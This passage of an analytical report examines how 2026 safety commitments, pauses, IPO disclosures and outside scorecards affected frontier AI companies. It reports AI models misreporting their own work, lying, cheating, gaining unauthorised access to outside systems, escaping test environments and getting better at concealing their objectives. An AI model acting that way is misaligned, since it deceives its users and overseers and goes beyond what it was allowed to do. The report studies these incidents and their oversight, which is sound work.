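Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. A small update can therefore undo some of a model's good behaviour, and a company that tested only major new models might have missed the problem.

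It is unclear whether the framework required OpenAI to shelve the model. The framework does not track deception as a risk. But OpenAI had written that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs a very high standard of alignment, because it could do serious damage even if nobody misused it. A model that oversteps its instructions would have trouble meeting that standard. OpenAI's managers could have reached this decision by applying the framework or by using their own judgement.

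They could also have reached it for commercial reasons. Customers are unlikely to trust an agent that misreports its own work, so the safer choice may also have been better for the product. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for an upgrade.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the replacement for GPT-6 Astra took fewer improper actions than its predecessor in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The company must have judged the remaining honesty problem acceptable, which shows how much a release depends on the standard the company sets.

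### Anthropic's restrictions and delays

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. Anthropic therefore had a serious reason for caution. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with the broad filters that caused so many complaints.

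This kind of restriction may do little to slow Anthropic, which could sell the model to its chosen partners and use it in its own research while it built filters for everyone else.

Anthropic did not pause in the summer, although its models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally gave them internet access. On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a role reversal, because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

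The two incidents differed in that OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment and Anthropic's models did not need to. But the problems were similar and only one company paused, which suggests that the managers' judgement mattered at least as much as the danger.

In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Neither proposal by itself delayed a model.

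#### The measures of 30 November

News reports of Amodei's November essay often treated several decisions as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that the company had delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks to work on safeguards. But in the essay, the six-week delay applies to pretraining, so the model does not exist yet. The pause in general releases is a separate measure that lasts until Anthropic has improved its misuse filters, and it has already delayed some launches.

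Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't name the model or give a date. These details matter because limiting internal use can slow research directly, and outsiders have no product launch to help them work out what happened.

Amodei described the pretraining delay as a precaution, and Anthropic may extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Existing Claude models stay available, as Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Amodei did not give this estimate as the reason for the delay, but it may have made a delay easier to justify.

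The transfer of staff could matter more than the six-week delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to safety and security work indefinitely. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Forecasters expect the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days because research continues during it, but researchers who have moved to security no longer contribute to that research. However, some of their new work may make models more useful, so the net effect on Anthropic's speed is unclear.

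The 14-day waiting period is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei proposes for the industry. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether any other company would follow. If rivals adopt even a 14-day wait, that will be good evidence for the race to the top, but if none do, Anthropic will have a commercial reason to end its own.

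### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The table has no cases from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that safety concerns never delayed their models. Any of them may have held a model back without announcing it, or announced it in less detail.

Johnson reports that Google's and Meta's models also escaped from internal test environments during the summer. Both companies, like Anthropic, announced updates to their leading models in the week that OpenAI launched Astra. OpenAI's rivals therefore had new products ready while it was dealing with the consequences of its own incident. Google and Meta could still have delayed their September releases because of the escapes, so the timing does not show that either company ignored them.

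### Pressure to release quickly

Companies have also cut the time for safety work. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months.

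OpenAI replied, reasonably, that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. A program can do in an afternoon what once took a team several weeks. But automated tests mostly check for dangers people have already thought of, and the tester's account of GPT-4 suggests that people need time to find dangers nobody has anticipated.

The same month, OpenAI added its competitor clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if a rival's were weaker. Fortune (2025) described the clause as a focus of criticism. Critics could therefore point to both the clause and the shorter testing time as signs of the same pressure.

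#### How long outsiders had in 2026

Testing periods are harder to establish for the models of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. If these testers started after the announcement, they had at most 27 days before the first customers received the model. That would be much longer than the few days reported in 2025 but much shorter than the six months for GPT-4. Some testers may have started earlier, and others may have had less time.

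The length of a testing period means little unless we know what the testers could do in it. Twenty-seven days with a finished model and access to its reasoning would be far more useful than the same period with a version the company was still changing. Testers who find a problem on the last day also need the company to be willing to delay the launch.

OpenAI's internal tests led the company to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, when the launch was only days or weeks away. The company had also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a new model before employees start using it, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. Such an early check can delay internal deployment, but it can also catch a fault that the company might otherwise discover just before launch.

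#### The time between releases

The gaps between major model releases have shrunk slightly in the table, which uses one model from each generation. One might expect the gaps to grow if safeguards were slowing companies a lot.

| Company | Model and release date | Days since the previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 451 |
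| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 392 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3, 4 March 2024 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 444 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 383 |

Both gaps fell by about two months. This rules out a slowdown large enough to reverse the trend, but not a smaller one. With more money, more chips and help from AI itself, the companies might have shortened the gaps by much more than two months without a slowdown. Two gaps per company are also very little data, and the companies decide which models get a new version number.

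Smaller releases come much more often. OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later in September, then GPT-6 Cyber in early November and GPT-6.2 the same month. Willison (2026) writes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Anthropic had released both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 by 3 September, and that OpenAI priced Astra the same as both.

Short periods can give a misleading picture of how fast a company releases models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said on 3 September that OpenAI was releasing models less quickly than its rivals. Less than four weeks later, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that OpenAI had been releasing models "at breakneck speed". Both descriptions were fair when they appeared. OpenAI had a quiet summer and then launched several models at once, so its pace looked slow or fast depending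 on the month.

### Why nobody knows how long the delays were

Astra's original launch date is not public, so the delay was not necessarily the 27 days between the August warning and the launch.

OpenAI's statement that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release fits delays of different lengths. The safeguards delayed the launch by 24 days if OpenAI had planned it for 10 August, but by two days if it had planned it for 1 September. If the earlier pause in RL had already pushed the launch back from July, the total delay would be more than 27 days.

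It is hard to say how much of Astra's delay was due to safety, because there were other possible causes in August. Astra came from the largest training run in OpenAI's history, and such a run can fall behind schedule for technical reasons. The US government was working out a voluntary process for reviewing new models, and companies did not know how long a review would take. Computing capacity was also tight. By 11 September, Astra was using so much of it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of capacity has a good reason to give a model to fewer people at first, whether or not the model is dangerous. None of this shows that OpenAI used safety as an excuse.

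A company that is late for ordinary reasons also has something to gain from blaming safety, because "we are being careful" sounds better to customers and regulators than "the software was not ready". A sincere pause can also serve the company's interests, and may help it keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that more of its researchers would leave if it did not pause. Several of its safety leaders had recently left.

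A company may also hide a safety delay because it does not want to reveal a weakness or worry its customers. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for its mission. Without dates and amounts, outsiders cannot check whether this adds up to a few weeks or a year. A list of announced delays will miss hidden delays and may include some that had little to do with safety.

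The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argued that pacing means giving oneself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. By that test, the length of a pause alone does not show whether it was sufficient. Outsiders also have to know whether the company really met the standard, which is hard to judge. Freedman warned that the answer will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

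GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative case so far. A newspaper reported the month of the planned launch, and the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release and named the tests on which the model had become worse. For most other delays, at least one of these details is missing. Companies could supply them by giving an outside assessor their launch plans before safety testing begins and letting the assessor publish how the actual launch differed from the plan. They might pad their plans to make later delays look shorter, but an assessor who saw several launches would probably notice.

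## Commercial results and what investors are told

A company that delays a launch for safety reasons might win back the lost sales, but only if buyers can tell which company is safer, care about the difference, and buy accordingly. Anthropic is the obvious company to examine because it has long promoted itself as a careful developer and had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

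### What buyers can see and what they want

Customers can see some kinds of safety much more easily than others. A bank that uses an AI agent will soon notice if the agent deletes files without permission or misreports its own work. It can't easily tell how well the developer protects the model's weights or whether the filters would stop a determined terrorist, and even the developer may not know. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

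Buyers therefore have to rely partly on reputation. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, described safety at Anthropic as "central to its brand" in Lauricella's interview *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. But specialists disagree about whether Anthropic deserves its reputation, and a buyer can hardly be expected to settle the question. A few days before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, as Nolan reported. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its safety reputation. He resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the debut.

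It is also uncertain whether buyers care. Rolfes expects trust to matter in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, and thinks a serious failure by an AI agent could slow sales to large companies, but this is an analyst's judgement. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had alarmed some of the startups that buy from them. A startup that builds its product on Claude may depend on better models arriving on time and would then see a pause as a supply problem, though banks and hospitals may see it differently.

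A survey of business buyers could help, but the result would depend heavily on the wording. Almost any manager will agree that safety is important, because agreeing requires no trade-off. A better survey would have the people who choose the models pick between, for example, one that has passed an outside safety audit and one that has not but costs 20% less. It would also have to define "safety", since many respondents would think of data privacy or accurate answers and few of biological weapons.

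Procurement rules are stronger evidence than survey answers because they determine actual purchases. If a government bought only from companies with a safety framework, having one would be commercially valuable whatever individual officials thought. But a procurement rule can also penalise a company for a safeguard, as happened to Anthropic when the Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose.

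### Anthropic's growth in 2026

Anthropic's sales grew extremely fast in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures from the company's filings, and the growth rates and first-quarter results can be calculated from them.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | Loss of $1.7 billion |
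| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. In the twelve months to the end of September, more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million.

Anthropic's reputation for safety may not explain its growth, which was fastest in the second quarter, shortly after the company had dropped its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary from June, notes that the ratings group SaferAI lowered Anthropic's grade while the company's valuation rose, and argues that customers do not act as a brake. Customers may still care about safety, since many of them probably never heard that the promise was dropped.

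Anthropic's revenue is not enough to establish how safety affected its sales, because too many other things changed at the same time. Much of the growth came from programmers and businesses using Claude to write software, who would have had good reason to buy a better coding tool even from a less careful company. On 12 June, the US government also ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which were still unavailable later that month.

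Model quality probably explains part of the slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others because users disliked several of its Opus models, Fable had problems with data retention, and Astra was impressive. Seasonal changes in use may also have contributed. OpenAI had the year's best-known AI security incident that summer and then its best-known pause, yet apparently still gained ground. This counts against both the view that safety records drive sales and the view that a pause must ruin them.

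The supply of computing also affected Anthropic's results. Rolfes said that if the company does not have the capacity, it "cannot sell the intelligence". In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it named as a main reason for its operating loss. When a company is short of chips, its revenue depends partly on how many it can rent, so safeguards that use chips also reduce sales. If Anthropic could have sold everything its chips produced that quarter, a filter that added 1% to the computing for each request would have cost it nearly $170 million in sales.

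Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what it spent a year earlier, so these customers were spending about nine times as much. If that held for all of Anthropic's earlier customers, they accounted for almost three-quarters of its third-quarter revenue. Safety may have helped to win them, but most of the growth since then would have come from the same customers using Claude more.

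Safety does not easily explain other American companies' choices. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), two Republican committee chairs found that startups and large firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Once a customer has downloaded one, the developer can no longer monitor its use or add filters.

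This suggests that price and convenience often matter more to these buyers than a developer's safeguards, though it doesn't prove that they are indifferent to safety. A company that sorts restaurant reviews has little reason to worry about biological weapons, and it may consider running a model on its own machines safer for its customers' data. The two chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which would help American developers whether or not they were careful.

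### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the US public, a company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, that lists risk factors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and began trading on 19 November, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

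Under US law, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or omits something important. They generally do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Investors can also sue over a misleading blog post, but they usually have to show that its author lied or was reckless. The State of AI argues that warning about catastrophe had little downside for Anthropic because it set the company apart from its rivals, whereas the same warning in a prospectus carries legal liability.

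The liability makes some parts of the filing more reliable than others. A company is most likely to get into trouble for leaving out a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list many. A sentence about what "may" happen is therefore weak evidence that the company expects it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but length alone doesn't measure how risky a company is. Statements about past events are more reliable. One example is Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The US securities regulator does not vouch for any of the filing, as its cover states.

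Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model for over a month to protect the weights from theft. The warning alone could be legal caution, but the delay was an actual slowdown caused by a safeguard.

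Anthropic was just as clear that too little safety could be expensive. It warned that misaligned models could undermine its research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Mills also notes that Anthropic admitted that its need for leading models could conflict with its safety practices, and that capabilities might advance faster than the safeguards for them. These warnings support the argument that safeguards prevent costly accidents, but they do not show that customers will pay more for a safer model.

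Anthropic presents safety as part of its identity. On the cover, it describes its status as a public benefit corporation as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. That status requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic is therefore telling investors that profit will not always come first, without promising that safety will raise profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might value the shares less because of this status. The record sum Anthropic raised shows that many investors accepted the arrangement, but not whether they would have paid more without it.

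#### The filing and the essays

Amodei has described many of the same subjects in essays for the general public, with a noticeably different emphasis.

| Subject | In the filing | In Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining | More than a month, to prevent theft of the weights | At least six weeks, for security and alignment |
| AI that improves AI | On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will lose to rivals without it | The law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before each major step |
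| Slowing down alone | On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but not much more | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has paused general releases |

If the two accounts describe the same delay, they are consistent. Amodei told the public that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and the company told investors that such measures could hurt its growth. Someone who read only the essay would learn more about the motive than about the possible cost to shareholders.

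The tension is sharper in the second row, where Anthropic told investors that its business depends on using AI to build better AI, and Amodei asked lawmakers to slow that work. Both positions can be sincere if the law slows every competitor equally. The filing helps explain why Amodei wanted others to slow down too.

In November, Anthropic went further toward slowing down on its own than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, so that it would sound as much like a normal business as possible. If so, legal liability had not made the filing a more reliable guide to Anthropic's intentions than the essays. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei calls the November measures experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to continue them.

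The filing also covers a narrower subject than the essays. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to everyone else. This is because the filing is meant to inform investors, and harm to outsiders matters to shareholders mainly when it leads to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. A similar filing by OpenAI would be a useful check, because the company would have to describe its own pauses and security incident under the same liability. OpenAI's lawyers were already working on offering documents in September, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

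### The dispute with the Pentagon

In one case, Anthropic clearly lost a customer because of a safeguard. The company refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, also designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label usually meant for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries.

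The contract at stake was worth about $200 million, or around four days of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter and about one day's by the third. The designation could cost much more, because it may drive away other customers. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

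A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. But in September, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, so the damage was not large enough to stop the company's growth. The damage may still have been considerable, since nobody knows how much Anthropic would have sold without the dispute. Some customers might also have liked Anthropic better for refusing, but total revenue doesn't measure that either.

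This case is unusual, which limits what it shows about other safeguards. Anthropic was restricting what a customer could do, while most of the measures in its safety framework make the model itself harder to misuse or steal. The government also went further than an ordinary dissatisfied customer, who could only take its business elsewhere. But the dispute is evidence against the claim that companies always abandon a safeguard once it becomes expensive. In the same month that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept its usage limits and lost the federal government as a customer.

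### The share price after the November delay

Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. Nolan reported a gain of roughly 7% at the open, and Parekh, citing Reuters, reported one of about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading. A simple reading is that investors approved of the delay, or at least did not mind it.

There are several reasons to doubt this reading. Investors may have been buying because of rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The delay was also partly known already, since the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus by 19 November. Amodei also announced several things at once, including a plan for legislation, and an investor who thought new rules would hurt smaller rivals could have bought the shares for that reason alone.

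The shares were also volatile before the essay came out. They had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before, and a gain of 8% to $98.85 implies that they had recovered to about $91.50 before the essay, a rise of more than 10% within days. Economists who study such reactions usually use months of earlier prices to estimate how a share normally moves, then subtract the movement of the whole market, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days.

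Both reported gains also come from early in the day, before investors had much time to read an essay of more than 4,000 words. The rise makes it unlikely that the announcement caused a panic, but it doesn't show that investors reward caution, because they may have concluded that a six-week delay would cost Anthropic very little.

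## Outside scorecards of frameworks and promises

Customers and investors cannot easily inspect a company's safeguards, but they can look up grades published by several outside groups. These groups rely mostly on documents that the companies chose to release. The grades are useful for comparing what companies have promised and how clearly, but much less useful for finding out whether a promise slowed a company down or helped it.

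### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the ratings group SaferAI graded the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. They drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully and firmly the text covered it. A company scored higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider".

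Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally:

| Area | What the graders looked for | Highest score | Median | Best passages combined |
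|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find dangers and trace how they could cause harm | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the company will accept, with measurable thresholds | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, misuse safeguards and checks that they keep working | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |

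Good practice is most developed in governance, but few companies have adopted it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance is the most developed area because AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had for a long time. Risk analysis may be weak because nobody yet has a reliable method for estimating how likely an AI disaster is.

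The companies did relatively well at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But nine scored zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

#### How a sentence becomes a score

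One criterion is whether a company has stated, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area; describing a scenario is enough. Meta got 75% because, for each area of risk, it listed "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but set no limit for loss of control over AI. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and explicitly set no limit for misalignment.

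Another grader could reasonably have put xAI ahead of Meta. xAI's limit is more precise, and Meta's list does not include how likely a catastrophe would have to be for Meta to consider the risk too high. Stelling and colleagues grade likelihood under a separate criterion, on which no company scored above 10%. Meta's score fell to 22% once they combined all the criteria on acceptable risk.

The score also does not depend on whether the limit is sensible. xAI could have received the same 50% if it had written "one million deaths" instead of one hundred. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good.

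#### Why the wording makes decisions hard to predict

METR found that most of the frameworks set conditions for halting a release or development. Stelling and colleagues scored how binding these conditions were. No company scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. For example, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". It could either shut the system down or keep it running without breaking this commitment.

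Outsiders can therefore often learn from a framework who will make a decision, but not what that person is likely to decide. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague wording also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitments. They think the frameworks are better for helping companies learn to manage risk than for holding them to account. Flexibility may be appropriate for learning, since a rigid rule written today could turn out to be a bad one.

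Some of the frameworks' wording became vaguer during the study. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly through an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress. In September 2025, it replaced this with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outside testers attack its safeguards. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more flexibility.

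Two details of the study affect how far readers can rely on its ranking. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which then came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, but a company that takes advice from its graders is likely to cover the points they look for. They also graded Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, when it still contained the promise to pause. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is therefore based on a version that is no longer in force.

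### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the sixteen companies had kept the commitments by the end of 2024.

They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no requirements, such as including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. A company got a point for each requirement if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had met it. A company that met a requirement but didn't disclose this got no point, the same as one that hadn't met it.

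The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 requirements (83%), Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple met only four requirements (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Early signatories also scored higher than later ones, but this is nearly the same finding, because the early signatories were those six companies and Inflection.

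#### Content marking and the security of weights

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92%. Half of the companies raised this average because they did not make models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points, as many as Apple earned in the entire study. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84%, which was higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of them followed a shared industry standard, which probably made this promise easier to keep.

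The lowest average score was for protecting model weights from theft. Wang and colleagues report it as 17% in one place and 23% in another because they count Palantir as meeting none of the three requirements in the text but all three in the table of scores. Most companies scored zero either way.

A company that scores zero here may still have good security. Publishing how it protects its weights could help thieves, and some of the sixteen companies mostly do not develop their own models. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken security, but point out that at least one company had publicly met each of the three requirements. Their reply is reasonable for basic facts, such as whether a company has a programme to detect disloyal employees, but less convincing for the details an outsider would need to judge whether the programme works.

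#### What the companies claimed

Some companies had already described how they were keeping their promises, and Wang and colleagues did not always agree with them. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing its models' capabilities and limitations, but it got no point for this because the researchers credited only sharing that went beyond public documents. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which also earned no point because the company did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

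The grading was generous in other respects, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company also undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A score of 53% could therefore be too low for companies that published little and too high for companies that undermined their own efforts.

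The scores are some evidence of which promises companies find easy to keep. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. This fits the modest version of the enabling claim, in which companies willingly keep the promises that also help their business. But the study does not establish that the promises changed what companies did, because many would have described their models' abilities anyway.

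### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than written promises. The fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. The institute, a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year to put pressure on companies through their reputations.

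Seven experts graded each area from A to F, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and Robert Trager, who helped develop some of the formal models of AI races. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts are independent of the companies, but some have strong public views on the subject. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

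| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies in both editions, one received a higher grade, four received a lower one and three kept the same grade. Some of these changes may be tiny. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by only 0.02. xAI's drop was larger, because a D requires a score of at least 1.0.

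The institute also added two indicators, one on military use and one on how companies respond to serious incidents, so a company's grade could have fallen without any change in its behaviour. The fact that more grades fell than rose is therefore weak evidence that public pressure on companies has failed.

#### Weakened pledges and existential safety

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Anthropic still came first, with an unchanged C+, because its pause commitment was only a small part of what the experts considered. The grade alone therefore doesn't show that the company had just given up its best-known promise.

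Russell went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The frameworks do give companies more freedom to release risky models than they used to, but OpenAI's managers still held one back. They cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after the index came out, following poor results in the company's own safety tests.

In July 2026, all nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans and research for preventing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The highest grade was a D+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies failed. The reviewers objected that much of the companies' research helps detect dangerous models but not prevent them. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades in this area in the previous edition.

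Companies could influence the evidence by answering the survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did so, while Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. None of the four that did not answer got more than a D-. They may have had little to report, but answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company loses marks for not answering. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence from October 2025, which a careful company might have declined to do because it disagreed with the statement.

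### Where the scorecards agree

Anthropic and OpenAI come first or second in all three studies, as the companies that appear in at least two of them show:

| Company | Framework text | White House commitments | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C | C |
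| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | – | – |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | – | F | D |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | – | – |

The percentages are not comparable across columns. Anthropic's 34% means its framework covers about a third of what the graders want from a mature industry with dangerous products. Its 80% means it published evidence of meeting 24 fairly basic requirements. A journalist could accurately cite the first figure to call the company careless or the second to call it reliable.

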